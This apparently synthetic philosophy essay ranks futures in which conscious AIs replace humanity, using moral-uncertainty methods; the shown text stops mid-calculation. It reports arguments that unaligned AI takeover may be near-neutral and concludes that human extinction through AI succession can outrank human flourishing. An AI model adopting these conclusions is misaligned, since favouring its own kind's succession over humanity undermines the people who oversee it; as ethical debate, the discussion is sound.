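# Ranking worlds where conscious AI replaces humanity under moral uncertainty

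## The outcome being ranked and the problem of moral uncertainty

Valuable succession is a possible future in which no humans remain and conscious artificial intelligences (AIs), living good lives, hold all the resources that people might otherwise have used. On the impartial view, an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains, whoever has it, so valuable succession ranks near the top of the possible futures. On the loyalist view, the survival and flourishing of humanity matter in their own right and the well-being of AIs cannot simply replace them, so the same future ranks near the bottom. Someone who finds both views credible has no obvious way to rank it. The study of moral uncertainty, a small field within ethics, offers several methods for doing so, but they do not all give the same answer.

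The disagreement also appears outside philosophy. Scott Alexander's essay *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) opens with a press account of Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015, at which the Google co-founder Larry Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" for preferring humans to future digital life. Musk replied that he was indeed pro-human. In the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse, a researcher at Forethought, makes a similar distinction between a "humanity forever" view, on which great futures stay recognisably human in their values, and a "worthy successor" view, on which they differ radically from humanity today. His distinction concerns whose values shape the future, whereas the impartial and loyalist views differ over whose well-being and survival count, and how.

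### The successors and the six worlds

By stipulation, the AIs in valuable succession are conscious and live well. Doubt on either point would lower the outcome's expected value. The stipulation removes that doubt and leaves only the moral question.

Philosophers disagree about what "living well" consists of. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), a series of essays for Forethought, describes a future full of "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no real autonomy or growth. That future is superb if pleasant experience is all that matters, but it loses nearly everything of value if knowledge and friendship matter too. The successors in valuable succession do well on every such account, because they are happy, get what they want, and have friends, projects and an understanding of the world. A loyalist's objection to valuable succession is therefore not that the successors' lives are shallow.

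Five other futures serve as points of comparison. All six are illustrations, not forecasts.

- Valuable succession: no humans remain, and conscious AIs with good lives hold all resources.
- Humans only: humans flourish with all resources, and there are no AIs with well-being.
- Shared world: humans flourish on a thousandth of all resources, and conscious AIs flourish on the rest.
- Modest human survival: humans live on Earth in ordinary conditions and achieve little more.
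- Empty succession: no humans remain, and the machines that replace them feel nothing.
- Suffering succession: no humans remain, and the AIs that replace them suffer.

Alexander describes two replacement scenarios close to worlds on this list. In the pessimistic one, which is empty succession, an unconscious machine whose only goal is to make paperclips kills everyone and converts the galaxy. In the optimistic one, AIs and cyborgs with recognisable hopes settle the galaxy, make art and argue about philosophy, while humans either stay on Earth or die out. Alexander treats whether humans survive as a detail, but for a loyalist it distinguishes shared world from valuable succession and may matter more than everything else in the story.

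### Extinction and existential risk

People who list good and bad futures often misclassify valuable succession because they treat the end of humanity and the loss of all value as one event. MacAskill describes a prevailing approach to the long-term future as trying to avoid futures of roughly zero value, and his two examples are human extinction and misaligned AI takeover. Valuable succession includes human extinction and might well follow from a misaligned takeover, so anyone sorting futures by those labels would assign it roughly zero value.

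Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from the same series, uses a narrower definition that excludes valuable succession. Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction as an outcome in which the human population goes to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of a best feasible future at 1, which allows valuable succession to score close to 1. Under this definition, one has to judge the successors before one can say whether extinction has happened. The definition also has no room for the loyalist's position, which can grant that the AIs' lives are valuable and still deny that they make up for the loss of humanity.

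The term "existential risk" has meant something different from the risk of human extinction since its early use. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined it as the risk of an outcome that would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Neither half of the definition mentions humans, although Bostrom also glossed it as a danger to humankind as a whole. He sorted these disasters into four kinds: in a "bang", intelligent life dies out suddenly; in a "crunch", human life continues but never develops into anything greater; in a "shriek", only a narrow band of what is possible and desirable is realised; and in a "whimper", a later civilisation drifts until the things we value have all but vanished. A loyalist could call valuable succession a whimper, but on the impartial view it need not be a disaster of any kind. It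 is not a bang, since intelligent life goes on, or a crunch, since no humans are left.

Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, makes the separation explicit. She first considers defining an existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species, but rejects this for two reasons. First, every species must eventually go extinct, at the latest with the heat death of the universe, so only a premature extinction could be a catastrophe. Second, from an impartial perspective, humans are special because of their high degree of sentience and their intelligence, so if another kind of being with both properties took over, including artificial intelligence, that "need not be a catastrophe". She therefore redefines an extinction catastrophe as the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Adding "sentient" makes empty succession clearly count as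 extinction, whereas Bostrom's "intelligent life" left this open to argument. But Greaves allows that a takeover by non-sentient AI might not be a catastrophe if that AI went on to create large numbers of other beings with good lives.

In a passage that appears in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, the philosopher Toby Ord similarly says that if humans give rise to new kinds of moral agents, the word "humanity" in his definition should cover them too.

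So either human extinction or existential catastrophe can happen without the other. In valuable succession, humans go extinct, but on an impartial view there is no existential catastrophe. Modest human survival is an existential catastrophe without extinction, which Bostrom calls a crunch, because almost all of the potential goes unused.

An article in Salon (2023) uses terms that suit the dispute better. Terminal extinction means that our species disappears for good. Final extinction means that we also leave no successors. Normative extinction means that we leave successors, but they lack something they ought to have. The article criticizes a cluster of movements, including transhumanism and longtermism, for caring about the second and third kinds but not the first. Valuable succession is terminal extinction without final extinction. Whether it is also normative extinction depends on what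 one thinks successors ought to have, and a loyalist may answer that they ought to be human, or at least our descendants.

### Outcomes and acts

Someone may think it wrong to bring about a succession and still rank the resulting world highly. Moorhouse and MacAskill allow for this in a footnote. On the scale they use, a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction can be more valuable than the certainty of a future that seems wonderful, so a person could hope for the gamble. That does not mean anyone should take it, since running large risks on other people's behalf may be very wrong.

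Alexander's essay illustrates the same distinction with a case in which scientists detect an alien fleet on its way to kill all humans and take Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably they are conscious individuals with hopes like ours. Alexander bets that even Page would side with the humans, and he explains this reaction by the basic rights to life, liberty and property. Those rights give a strong reason to fight the fleet, but they have little bearing on how good the galaxy would be long after the aliens had won. A defender of the impartial view could resist the aliens to the end and still concede that their civilisation would be splendid. Alexander says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AIs that did not want to replace us by force.

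Some objections to succession, however, concern the outcome itself and would remain even if the transition were peaceful. *Why I am not a successionist* defends a preference for a future in which our actual descendants spread over the planets, even if they do so more slowly and with less total value by some objective count. It also grants that if human extinction were nearly inevitable, a worthy AI successor would be worth trying to build. The essay therefore ranks worlds with human descendants first, those with worthy AI successors second, and those with neither last.

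The ranking compares outcomes, so it leaves aside how humanity ended, whether by violence or by a slow decline in births, and whose rights were violated along the way. A world's high rank does not make it permissible to bring that world about.

### Credence, choiceworthiness and comparison

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) introduces the subject with Alice, who has £20 to spend. She could eat at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets, which would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows every relevant fact about what the money would do. She does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she does not know whether buying the meal is permissible, and more research on malaria would not tell her. Her uncertainty is moral rather than factual. Someone undecided about valuable succession is in the same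 position, because the stipulations have already settled the facts.

Alice's credence in a moral view is her degree of belief that it is correct, from 0 to 100%. She might have a credence of 60% that she must give the money away and 40% that she may keep it. MacAskill and colleagues write credences as precise numbers for convenience and say that the exact values don't matter.

Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons a view gives for choosing an option. MacAskill and colleagues sometimes use "moral value" as a synonym, so the term can apply to whole worlds as well as to Alice's options. The choiceworthiness of a world is how strongly a view favours it.

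Moral views differ in how much information they give about choiceworthiness. Some give only an ordinal scale, which ranks options from best to worst. If such a view assigns three worlds the numbers 3, 2 and 1, the numbers 100, 2 and 1 would represent it equally well, because only the order matters. Other views give a cardinal scale, on which the relative sizes of the gaps also matter. This is usually an interval scale, like temperature. Multiplying every value by the same positive number and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, does not change the view, because the ratios between gaps stay the same. Some views give only a partial order, since they treat some pairs of options as incomparable.

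Gambles are one way to get a cardinal scale for worlds. If a view ranks getting some future for certain equally with a gamble that yields the best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise, Moorhouse and MacAskill assign that future the value *p*. The method works only for views whose preferences among gambles are complete and consistent in certain standard ways, and they accept that a reasonable view might not meet these conditions. A loyalist who says only that worlds with humans rank above worlds without them hasn't said how much better they are, so the claim doesn't provide a cardinal scale.

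Even two views with cardinal scales may lack a common unit. An intertheoretic comparison is a claim about how the size of a difference in value on one view compares with the size of a difference on another. Bykvist's *Uncertainty and Utilitarianism* gives an example in which a museum visit offers a higher pleasure and a spa visit a slightly more intense lower one. On John Stuart Mill's theory, which ranks pleasures by quality, the museum has a value of 10 and the spa 2. On a theory that counts only quantity, the museum has 4 and the spa 5. Bykvist reasons that someone with equal credence in the two theories should go to the museum, because it is better by 8 points on Mill's theory and worse by only 1 on the other.

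That reasoning holds only if a point is worth the same on both theories. Multiplying the second theory's values by 20, to 80 and 100, leaves it unchanged as an interval scale, but 20 points now favour the spa and 8 favour the museum. (Bykvist gives the original numbers but not the multiplication.) Neither theory rules out this multiplication, so the basis for comparing their points has to come from outside them.

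Bykvist thinks such comparisons make sense when both theories concern the same kind of value, as these two do, but seem impossible between theories as different as utilitarianism and Kantianism. The impartial and loyalist views fall between these cases, since both can recognise well-being as good but the loyalist view adds a value that the impartial view lacks.

### Does moral uncertainty matter?

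Some philosophers deny that moral uncertainty has any bearing on what one ought to do. Bykvist puts the objection most bluntly as the claim that you ought to do what you ought to do, whether or not you are certain about it. By this reasoning, if the impartial view is true, valuable succession belongs near the top of the ranking, and someone who puts it in the middle out of doubt has made a mistake. *Rationality and Moral Risk* (Tarsney 2017) discusses this position as normative externalism and answers arguments by Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman. Weatherson's best-known charge is that hedging between moral theories is moral fetishism, because people who hedge care about being in the right when they should care about the people their choices affect.

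The standard reply uses the example of a diner choosing from a menu. The diner has some credence in common-sense morality, which permits eating factory-farmed meat, and some in a view that forbids it. Both views permit the vegetables, so only the meat risks wrongdoing, and it seems reasonable to hedge by ordering the vegetables. Bykvist holds that this is reasonable even if eating meat is in fact harmless. The diner can reach this conclusion without any intertheoretic comparison. Alice's case can have the same structure. If every view she takes seriously permits the gift and one of them forbids the meal, she should buy the bed nets.

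The externalist can still insist that the diner who orders meat does nothing wrong if meat is permissible. Bykvist replies by separating two senses of "ought". What one objectively ought to do does not depend on one's beliefs, and the externalist is right about that sense. But a diner who does not know which view is true cannot use it to choose, and there is a further question about what is reasonable given what she believes. Tarsney makes a more fundamental argument, that the demands of practical rationality derive from an agent's beliefs about the value of her options. On that account, it is hard to see how moral beliefs could be irrelevant. This seems the stronger reply, because it does not depend on intuitions about the diner case. The aim in ranking the six worlds is therefore to find the order that a rational and morally conscientious person with given credences would prefer. This is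 close to what MacAskill and colleagues mean by calling one option more "appropriate" than another.

A less radical opponent accepts that moral beliefs matter but says people should follow whichever moral view they find most probable. A diner who leans slightly towards common-sense morality would then ignore the risk that eating meat is wrong. If the impartial and loyalist views were the only options, raising credence in the impartial view from 49% to 51% would move valuable succession from near the bottom of the ranking to near the top.

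Simple hedging resolves only some cases, however. Bykvist changes the menu case so that the diner hates the vegetarian dish and has some credence in a form of egoism that forbids her to order it. Every choice then risks a wrong. Some pairs among the six worlds are as easy to rank as the options on the original menu. For example, suffering succession is not better than valuable succession on either view. Comparing valuable succession with modest human survival is more like the altered case, because valuable succession is far better on the impartial view but worse on the loyalist view. Whichever order the doubter chooses, she gives something up on one of the views.

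## How the impartial view and the loyalist view value the six worlds

Combining the impartial and loyalist views requires knowing how each ranks the six worlds and, for most methods, how large the gaps in value between them are. The arguments for the two views determine most of each ranking but mostly don't determine the size of the gaps.

### Shiller's argument for replacement

Valuable succession ranks near the top on the impartial view because conscious AIs could get more well-being than humans out of the same resources. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (*Bioethics*, 2017) uses this idea in a four-premise argument that humanity should bring about its own extinction once it can create artificial beings with much better lives.

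1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way they wish. Such minds could be conscious, fall in love, write novels and enjoy the beauty of a theorem.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out the flaws that evolution gave to humans, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. If a fairly small sacrifice on our part would make the people of the future much better off, we ought to make it, even when it changes which individuals come to exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
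4. Resources are finite, and the land, energy and materials that sustain humans would do more good if they sustained artificial beings.

The third premise is the argument's main moral claim. Shiller supports it with a principle that most people already accept: we should not benefit ourselves when future generations would lose far more than we gain. His example is global warming. If we keep warming the planet for our own gain, the people who later suffer from it will exist only because of that decision, since a different policy would have led to different people. As long as their lives are worth living, the decision makes none of them worse off, yet it still seems wrong. Shiller infers that it must be wrong because it means choosing a lower level of well-being overall. But if we have a duty not to choose lower levels, we should expect a matching duty to choose higher ones. He adds that most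 policies with large effects on the far future do both good and harm, so anyone who counted only the harm would have to reject policies that are good on balance.

Someone can accept all this and still resist the conclusion, because the principle applies only when we would lose little. Shiller limits the loss by ruling out force and suicide. Each human generation could be smaller than the one before, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. A loyalist would reply that the end of humanity is itself a large loss, however comfortable the last generation may be. The impartial and loyalist views disagree about whether to count it as one, so the principle cannot decide between them.

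Shiller also considers whether human life has some value that artificial life would lack. If imperfections make our lives deeper, he answers, designers could give artificial beings whatever imperfections are good for them, and evolution is unlikely to have produced the ideal mix. He expects perfecting humans through medicine and genetics to be harder than starting afresh, and points out that even perfected humans would need food and a good deal of space. Humans may add to the diversity of the world, but he says artificial beings could be more diverse still. A few small human communities could also remain, since the value of preserving a species is unlikely to depend on keeping a large population.

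Shiller's last suggestion moves him from valuable succession to something very like shared world. The change matters greatly to a loyalist, but Shiller gives up almost nothing by making it, because a small human population uses few of the resources that would otherwise go to artificial beings.

Shiller's conclusion is about what humanity should do. He thinks replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing", but perhaps not a duty, and a right to reproductive freedom might permit us to refuse. He grants that a reader could treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. The reader could doubt that artificial minds are possible or that we could recognise them, hold that something about humans is irreplaceable, or deny that we owe much to future generations. The stipulations about valuable succession rule out the first reply, and the second is the loyalist's.

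### Replacing people one at a time

Shiller does not say why the well-being of future generations matters, so it is unclear how far the case for replacement depends on the impartial view's method of adding up well-being. Philosophers who study replacement test this with a sequence of worlds. Suppose that the resources that sustain one happy human could sustain ten AIs, each with 100 times that human's well-being. Starting with 100 humans and replacing them one at a time gives 99 humans and 10 AIs after the first step, and no humans and 1,000 AIs after the last. If every step makes the world better, and if "better than" carries over from step to step, then the world with only AIs is the best in the sequence.

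On a total view, a world's value is the sum of everyone's well-being. If each human has a well-being of 1 and each AI has a well-being of 100, each step subtracts 1 from that sum and adds 1,000. The sum rises from 100 to 100,000 over the whole sequence.

On an average view, the newcomers raise the average because each is better off than the humans. The average goes from 1 to about 10.1 at the first step and reaches 100 at the end.

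Each step is also an improvement on a simple prioritarian view, even though such a view gives extra weight to the worse off, who here are the humans. This view takes the square root of each individual's well-being before adding, so a human contributes 1 and an AI contributes 10. Replacing one human with ten AIs therefore takes away 1 and adds 100, a smaller gain than on the total view. Even a theory that ignored all well-being above the best human level would count each step as an improvement, because ten lives at that level are better than one.

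Valuable succession can therefore be preferable on views other than the total view, although if priority goes to worse-off groups, and not just to worse-off individuals, the sequence can stop before the last humans disappear. Another theory that resists the sequence holds that a world can be better only if it is better for someone, and that nobody benefits when happy beings come into existence. On this theory, no step makes the world better or worse, because worlds with different populations are incomparable. It therefore doesn't support the loyalist's claim that the world without humans is worse.

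In the six worlds, AIs are assumed to produce 1,000 times as much well-being as humans from the same resources. This factor is the product of the two figures in the sequence. Nobody has measured it, and the true factor could be far higher or lower.

All this assumes that the successors have well-being. In debates over AI safety, the harder case is unaligned AI, meaning AI that does not share human preferences. Some writers argue that even this need not be a disaster on a total utilitarian view. Unlike an asteroid that killed everyone, unaligned AIs would probably build a civilisation of their own. Their goals might look arbitrary to us, but a conscious AI could take satisfaction in making paperclips much as some people do in owning luxury watches. On the total utilitarian view, then, the value of aligning AI with human preferences is unclear and perhaps close to neutral. On a view that values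 the survival of the human species, alignment is clearly valuable, and so is delaying advanced AI if it poses any real risk of extinction. On a view that cares mainly about people alive now, alignment is again valuable, but a long delay could do more harm than good by postponing cures and wealth. These writers give a separate verdict for each view, so someone unsure which view is right still has to combine them.

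### The case for loyalty to humanity

Critics usually accuse the loyalist view of speciesism. They say it ranks worlds by which species lives in them, much as a racist ranks people by race. Shiller makes a version of this charge when he compares attachment to our own species with bias in favour of one's own sex, race or subculture.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams answered this charge in his essay "The Human Prejudice". He held that humans can give special importance to humans without believing that humans matter more to the universe, because the universe has no point of view from which anything matters. He also thought the parallel with racism was weak, because people openly give someone's being human as sufficient reason to help them, while racists seldom offer skin colour alone as their reason and tend to fall back on false claims about intelligence or character. Williams then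 imagined benevolent, fair-minded aliens who are better than we are at running peaceful societies and propose to take charge of humanity, which would end its independence and perhaps its culture. He thought a human who asked only whether the plan was for the best would have overlooked the question of whose side to be on. Williams's aliens are a better test of loyalty than Alexander's murderous fleet, since rights to life and property explain less of the resistance to kindly administrators.

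A defender of the impartial view can reply that an AI's happiness matters to the AI, just as a stranger's happiness matters to the stranger, so she doesn't need the universe to have a point of view. Williams shows that loyalty to humanity need not be a confusion or a crude prejudice, which is enough to justify some credence in it, but he does not show that impartiality is a mistake. Taking humanity's side is also an act, not a judgment about which world is better, so a loyalist who ranks valuable succession low must also hold that the world in which her side disappears is worse.

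An analogy with the family makes this further claim more plausible. Most people would refuse to have their relatives sterilised or killed so that smarter, kinder and happier people could take their place. They would also see the result as a loss, even if total well-being went up and they had no part in bringing it about. Some opponents of succession feel the same way about humanity. They might still accept gradual improvement of humans, since our ancestors also evolved from apes by small changes, each generation descending from the one before. They contrast this with an imagined history in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, then peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The chimpanzees would have lost their line of descent, even if the llamas were admirable.

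The analogy has a weakness. A mother who prefers her own children doesn't expect the neighbours to prefer them too, so her preference seems to be about her relation to the children and not about how good the outcome is. The loyalist can answer that everyone now trying to rank the six worlds belongs to the human family, so it is reasonable for them to rank from the human standpoint, though this gives an alien no reason to share their ranking. Whether the loyalty should count depends on whether people still endorse it after thinking about it, not on whether evolution built it into us. Evolution also seems to have given people an urge to hurt their rivals, which most of us try to suppress.

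Some opponents of succession argue instead that people cannot fully spell out what they value. A visitor might prefer a real forest to a plastic one that is greener and better on every other feature the visitor thought to list. This is a good reason to distrust any simple formula for a worthy successor, but it has less force against valuable succession, where the successors do well on every account of a good life.

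### Eigenism and the size of a discount

So far the loyalist view has no numbers attached to it. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes a formula for partial concern that could supply some. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and the paper applies the same formula to people, communities and AIs:

*S* = Σ *c*(*i*) × *w*(*i*)

Here *i* runs over every being that has well-being, and *w*(*i*) is how well that being is doing. *c*(*i*) is the being's connectedness to the person or community making the evaluation, measured by how much of the evaluator's "pattern" the being carries, which includes memories, values, relationships and history. An adherent of Eigenism tries to increase the sum *S*. The formula gives egoism if connectedness is 1 for oneself and 0 for everyone else, and utilitarianism if it is 1 for everyone. Hendrycks thinks the right setting lies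 in between, with high values for family and friends and very low but positive ones for strangers.

A community's pattern consists of things like its laws, civic memory and local history. Hendrycks asks whether the mayor of Chicago should sell the city's parks to pay for a supercomputer that runs a new AI with pleasures thousands of times more intense than ours. A utilitarian would have to support the sale if the AI's bliss exceeded the loss. Hendrycks thinks the sale would betray the mayor's office, because the mayor acts as a trustee for the people of Chicago and the AI has no connection to them.

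Eigenism discounts the well-being of unfamiliar AIs, counting each unit as some fraction of a unit of human well-being. The ranking of valuable succession depends on whether AI well-being gets this reduced weight or none at all. Suppose first that the same fraction applies to every AI, however many there are. If valuable succession contains 100 units of well-being and AIs are 1,000 times as efficient as humans at producing well-being, the humans only world contains 0.1 units. The table shows how different discounts affect valuable succession.

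| Weight of AI well-being relative to human well-being | Valuable succession | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 100 | 0.1 |
| 1/2 | 50 | 0.1 |
| 1/100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1/10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The humans-only world ranks above valuable succession only if AI well-being counts for less than a thousandth as much as human well-being. Someone who thinks an AI's happiness matters a hundredth as much as a person's should still prefer valuable succession by a factor of ten, even though she may feel like a loyalist. The discount would have to be far steeper to put modest human survival ahead as well, because humans confined to Earth use only a tiny part of all resources. A loyalist who wants to keep the usual order must exclude AI well-being, cap the total amount it can contribute, or give humanity's survival a value separate from the sum of well-being.

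### Does Eigenism prevent replacement?

Hendrycks claims that Eigenism can avoid replacement with a rule against double counting. The rule treats a pattern as a collection of separate pieces of information and splits the credit for each piece equally among all who carry it. If a million AIs all know English, each gets a millionth of the credit for it. Hendrycks takes the idea from the Shapley value, a method in game theory for dividing credit among people who jointly produce a result. He says that the rule is not an intrinsic part of Eigenism.

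An appendix to the paper describes a case where a very large number of barely happy strangers join a flourishing community. The strangers carry only generic pieces of its pattern, such as a common language. However many arrive, their combined connectedness cannot exceed those pieces' share of the pattern. They also take some credit for those pieces away from the existing members. *S* changes by approximately the connectedness that moves to the newcomers, multiplied by the newcomers' well-being minus the members'. Since the newcomers are worse off, *S* falls.

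But the successors in valuable succession are more than barely happy. If the newcomers are better off than the members, the same calculation gives a gain. Hendrycks does not work out this case, but we can calculate a simplified version. Suppose a community's pattern has 100 equally important pieces, each human has a well-being of 1 and each AI has a well-being of 100. If only humans exist, their connectedness adds up to 1 and *S* is 1. Now suppose AIs who carry five of the pieces replace all the humans. The AIs' connectedness adds up to 0.05 however many there are, so *S* rises from 1 to 0.05 × 100 = 5.

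The rule against double counting therefore cancels the factor of 10 in the replacement sequence, which comes from the AIs' greater numbers, but not the factor of 100, which comes from how well each AI lives. Replacement now wins if the AIs together carry more than 1% of the community's pattern. It is hard to say whether they would. In Hendrycks's illustrative estimates for a single person, all the strangers in the world together hold about 0.7% of her pattern. Successors that remote would fall just short of the threshold, but AIs that had inherited human languages, science and literature might well pass it.

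In the same simplified case, the shared world does better than either alternative. The AIs so heavily outnumber the humans that they account for nearly all the value of the five common pieces, while the surviving humans keep the other 95. The total is about 5.95, with 0.95 from the humans and 5 from the AIs. This result holds only if enough humans survive to sustain their part of the pattern, which even a thousandth of all resources would allow.

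Eigenism also differs from the loyalist view in what it values about humans. Because total connectedness cannot exceed 1, a galaxy of humans would score no higher than a single planet of equally happy humans with the same pattern. Our connectedness to our distant descendants fades too, because information degrades with each generation. Hendrycks accepts this and says that beings a million years from now will be alien to us. Eigenism therefore doesn't give loyalists a reason to hope that humans will still be flourishing by then.

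The formula has other problems. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a critical reply to the paper, argues that similarity has no moral importance in itself. If two alien species had the same intelligence and capacity for pleasure and pain, but one had a brain more like ours, Eigenism implies that we should care more about that species. It also implies that we have slightly more reason to help someone who shares our favourite colour. The scale of the partiality is also hard to accept. According to the reply, Eigenism makes each of us matter 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger, and the paper's current estimates imply a ratio of about 900 billion.

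The rule against double counting has the worst implications. It implies that making a million copies of a person being tortured, all in the same condition, would not make the world worse, because the copies would share the weight he already has. It also implies that in a world where everyone is miserable, adding many slightly less miserable people would be a great improvement, because they would take weight from those who are worse off. The happy AIs in the example above raise *S* in the same way.

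These objections count more against Eigenism than against loyalty in general. *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible* also argues that we should help our families for their own sake, and not because they resemble us. A loyalist can agree, because on the family analogy shared descent and history tie her to other humans, and a stranger's child does not become hers by having a similar mind. But if she gives up Hendrycks's measure of connectedness, she loses the only available formula for turning her loyalty into numbers.

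### Values for the six worlds

The values below are illustrative and do not appear in any of the works discussed above. They are based on the description of the worlds, the assumption that AIs are 1,000 times as efficient as humans, and some choices that could reasonably have been different.

| World | Impartial view | Loyalist view |
|---|---|---|
| Valuable succession | 100 | 0 |
| Shared world | 99.9 | 90 |
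| Humans only | 0.1 | 100 |
| Modest human survival | Just above 0 | 40 |
| Empty succession | 0 | 0 |
| Suffering succession | −100 | 0 |

The impartial values measure total well-being on a scale that gives 100 to valuable succession and 0 to a world with no well-being. In shared world, the AIs have 99.9% of the resources, so they produce 99.9 units. The humans add only 0.0001, too little to change the rounded total. Humans only scores 100 divided by 1,000, or 0.1. Modest human survival scores far less because its inhabitants use only one planet's resources, but its score stays above 0 as long as their lives are good on the whole. Empty succession scores 0 because it contains nobody who could be well or badly off.

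The score for the humans-only world depends entirely on how efficient AIs are assumed to be. If AIs were only ten times as efficient as humans, it would be 10. If the two were equally efficient, the humans-only world would tie with valuable succession and shared world, and if humans were more efficient, it would be the best of the six. The value of −100 for suffering succession also rests on an assumption, that the AIs there suffer exactly as much as the AIs in valuable succession flourish. Their suffering could easily be more or less intense, and some people think that a unit of suffering outweighs a unit of happiness. Changing the value to −1,000 would leave the order of the worlds unchanged but greatly widen the range of impartial values.

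The loyalist values are for a strict version of the view, which excludes AI well-being from the ranking. Humans only is best because humanity flourishes with everything it could use. Shared world comes second because humanity still flourishes there. Modest human survival ranks third because humanity survives but achieves very little. The other three worlds have no humans, so they all score 0.

The 90 and the 40 are judgements. Shared world loses only 10 points on the assumption that humanity's thousandth of the resources is still enough for humans to flourish far beyond Earth. Shiller's remark that preserving a species may require no more than a token population also lends some support to a small deduction. A loyalist who minded living alongside vastly more numerous AIs might give Shared world 60, and one who cared only that humanity flourished might give it 99.

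We can check such figures by considering gambles. A loyalist who accepts the table should be indifferent between modest human survival for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of humans only and a 60% chance of human extinction. If she would demand better odds before risking extinction, her figure should be higher than 40. The same test shows how demanding the impartial values are, since someone who accepts them should be indifferent between humans only for certain and a gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of valuable succession and an empty universe otherwise.

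The most doubtful entry in the loyalist column is the 0 for suffering succession. It follows from giving AI well-being no weight, which implies that a universe full of suffering AIs is no worse than an empty one. Many people who are loyal to humanity would reject this. A milder loyalist view would put suffering succession below 0, and a harsher one might put valuable succession below 0 as well.

The two columns also lack a common unit. The best of the six worlds on each view scores 100, but this doesn't show that losing the humans-only world would be as bad on the loyalist view as losing the valuable-succession world would be on the impartial view.

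## Maximizing expected choiceworthiness with a common unit

If the impartial and loyalist views did share a unit, someone unsure between them could rank the six worlds by taking averages. For each world, she would multiply its value on each view by her credence in that view and add the results. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC) is the rule of preferring whatever has the highest average:

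*EC*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*T*) × *CW*(*A*, *T*)

Here *A* is an option, *T* runs over the moral views in which she has some credence, *P*(*T*) is her credence in *T*, and *CW*(*A*, *T*) is the choiceworthiness of *A* according to *T*.

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, illustrates the rule with a lottery winner who wants to give money away. She is 40% confident that she should give wherever the money does most good and 60% confident that she has special obligations to her family. On the first view, a donation to a malaria charity is worth 1,000 and a gift to relatives 10. On the second, the donation is worth 40 and the gift 60. The donation's expected choiceworthiness is 1,000 × 0.4 + 40 × 0.6 = 424, and the gift's is 10 × 0.4 + 60 × 0.6 = 40. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness therefore favours the charity, although she thinks the family view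 more likely, because the gift is better by only 20 on that view and worse by 990 on the other.

### Why treat moral uncertainty like other uncertainty?

MEC is modeled on expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose when one is unsure about ordinary facts. MacAskill and Ord, in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* (2018), defend MEC for cases where every moral view has a cardinal scale and the scales share a unit. MacAskill and colleagues argue that nobody thinks uncertainty about biology needs its own decision theory, so it would be arbitrary to make an exception for morality.

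The exception can't be defended just by saying that moral truths are necessary, because we can be uncertain about necessary truths too. The impartial view is either true or false, and no chance is involved as there is with a coin toss. The same holds for the claim that the 1,000th decimal digit of π is a 7, yet someone who hasn't worked it out should have a credence of 10% that it is. She should also be willing to pay 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if it is.

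People often can't tell whether their uncertainty is factual or moral. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Sophie, who is sure that she shouldn't eat any animal that is a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She doesn't know whether her doubt is about what chickens can experience, which is a factual question, or about what makes something a person, which is a moral one. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, she might have to work hard to diagnose hers before deciding what to eat. Doubts about AI successors often mix factual and moral questions in the same way.

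MEC also handles compromises well. Susan, another of their characters, is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. One of her options is extremely wrong if it does, another is extremely wrong if it doesn't, and a third is slightly wrong either way. The third seems sensible, even though she is certain it isn't the best. She could never choose it by following the most probable view. That rule's results also depend on how one counts views. Someone with 60% credence in the impartial view and 40% in the loyalist view would follow the impartial view, but if she noticed that it came in two barely different versions and gave each 30%, she would have to switch to the loyalist view. Under MEC, splitting a view like this makes no difference.

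### The six worlds on one scale

To apply MEC to the six worlds, we need a unit common to both views. The impartial and loyalist views agree that the humans-only world is better than a universe in which nobody is well off. If we assume they also agree on how much better, we can set that difference to 1 on both views. The table below gives the values from the previous section in this unit, and its last column gives the expected choiceworthiness for someone with 10% credence in the impartial view. These figures are illustrative, and the calculations with the six worlds here and below do not come from the works discussed.

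| World | Impartial view | Loyalist view | Expected value at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared world | 999 | 0.9 | 100.7 |
| Valuable succession | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Humans only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Modest human survival | Just above 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Empty succession | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Suffering succession | −1,000 | 0 | −100 |

If *p* is her credence in the impartial view, valuable succession has an expected value of 1,000*p*, modest human survival has 0.4 × (1 − *p*), and the humans-only world has 1 whatever *p* is. Valuable succession overtakes modest human survival when *p* reaches about 0.04% and the humans-only world when *p* reaches 0.1%. Someone 99% confident in the loyalist view should therefore still rank valuable succession well above the humans-only world, in which humanity flourishes with everything it could use.

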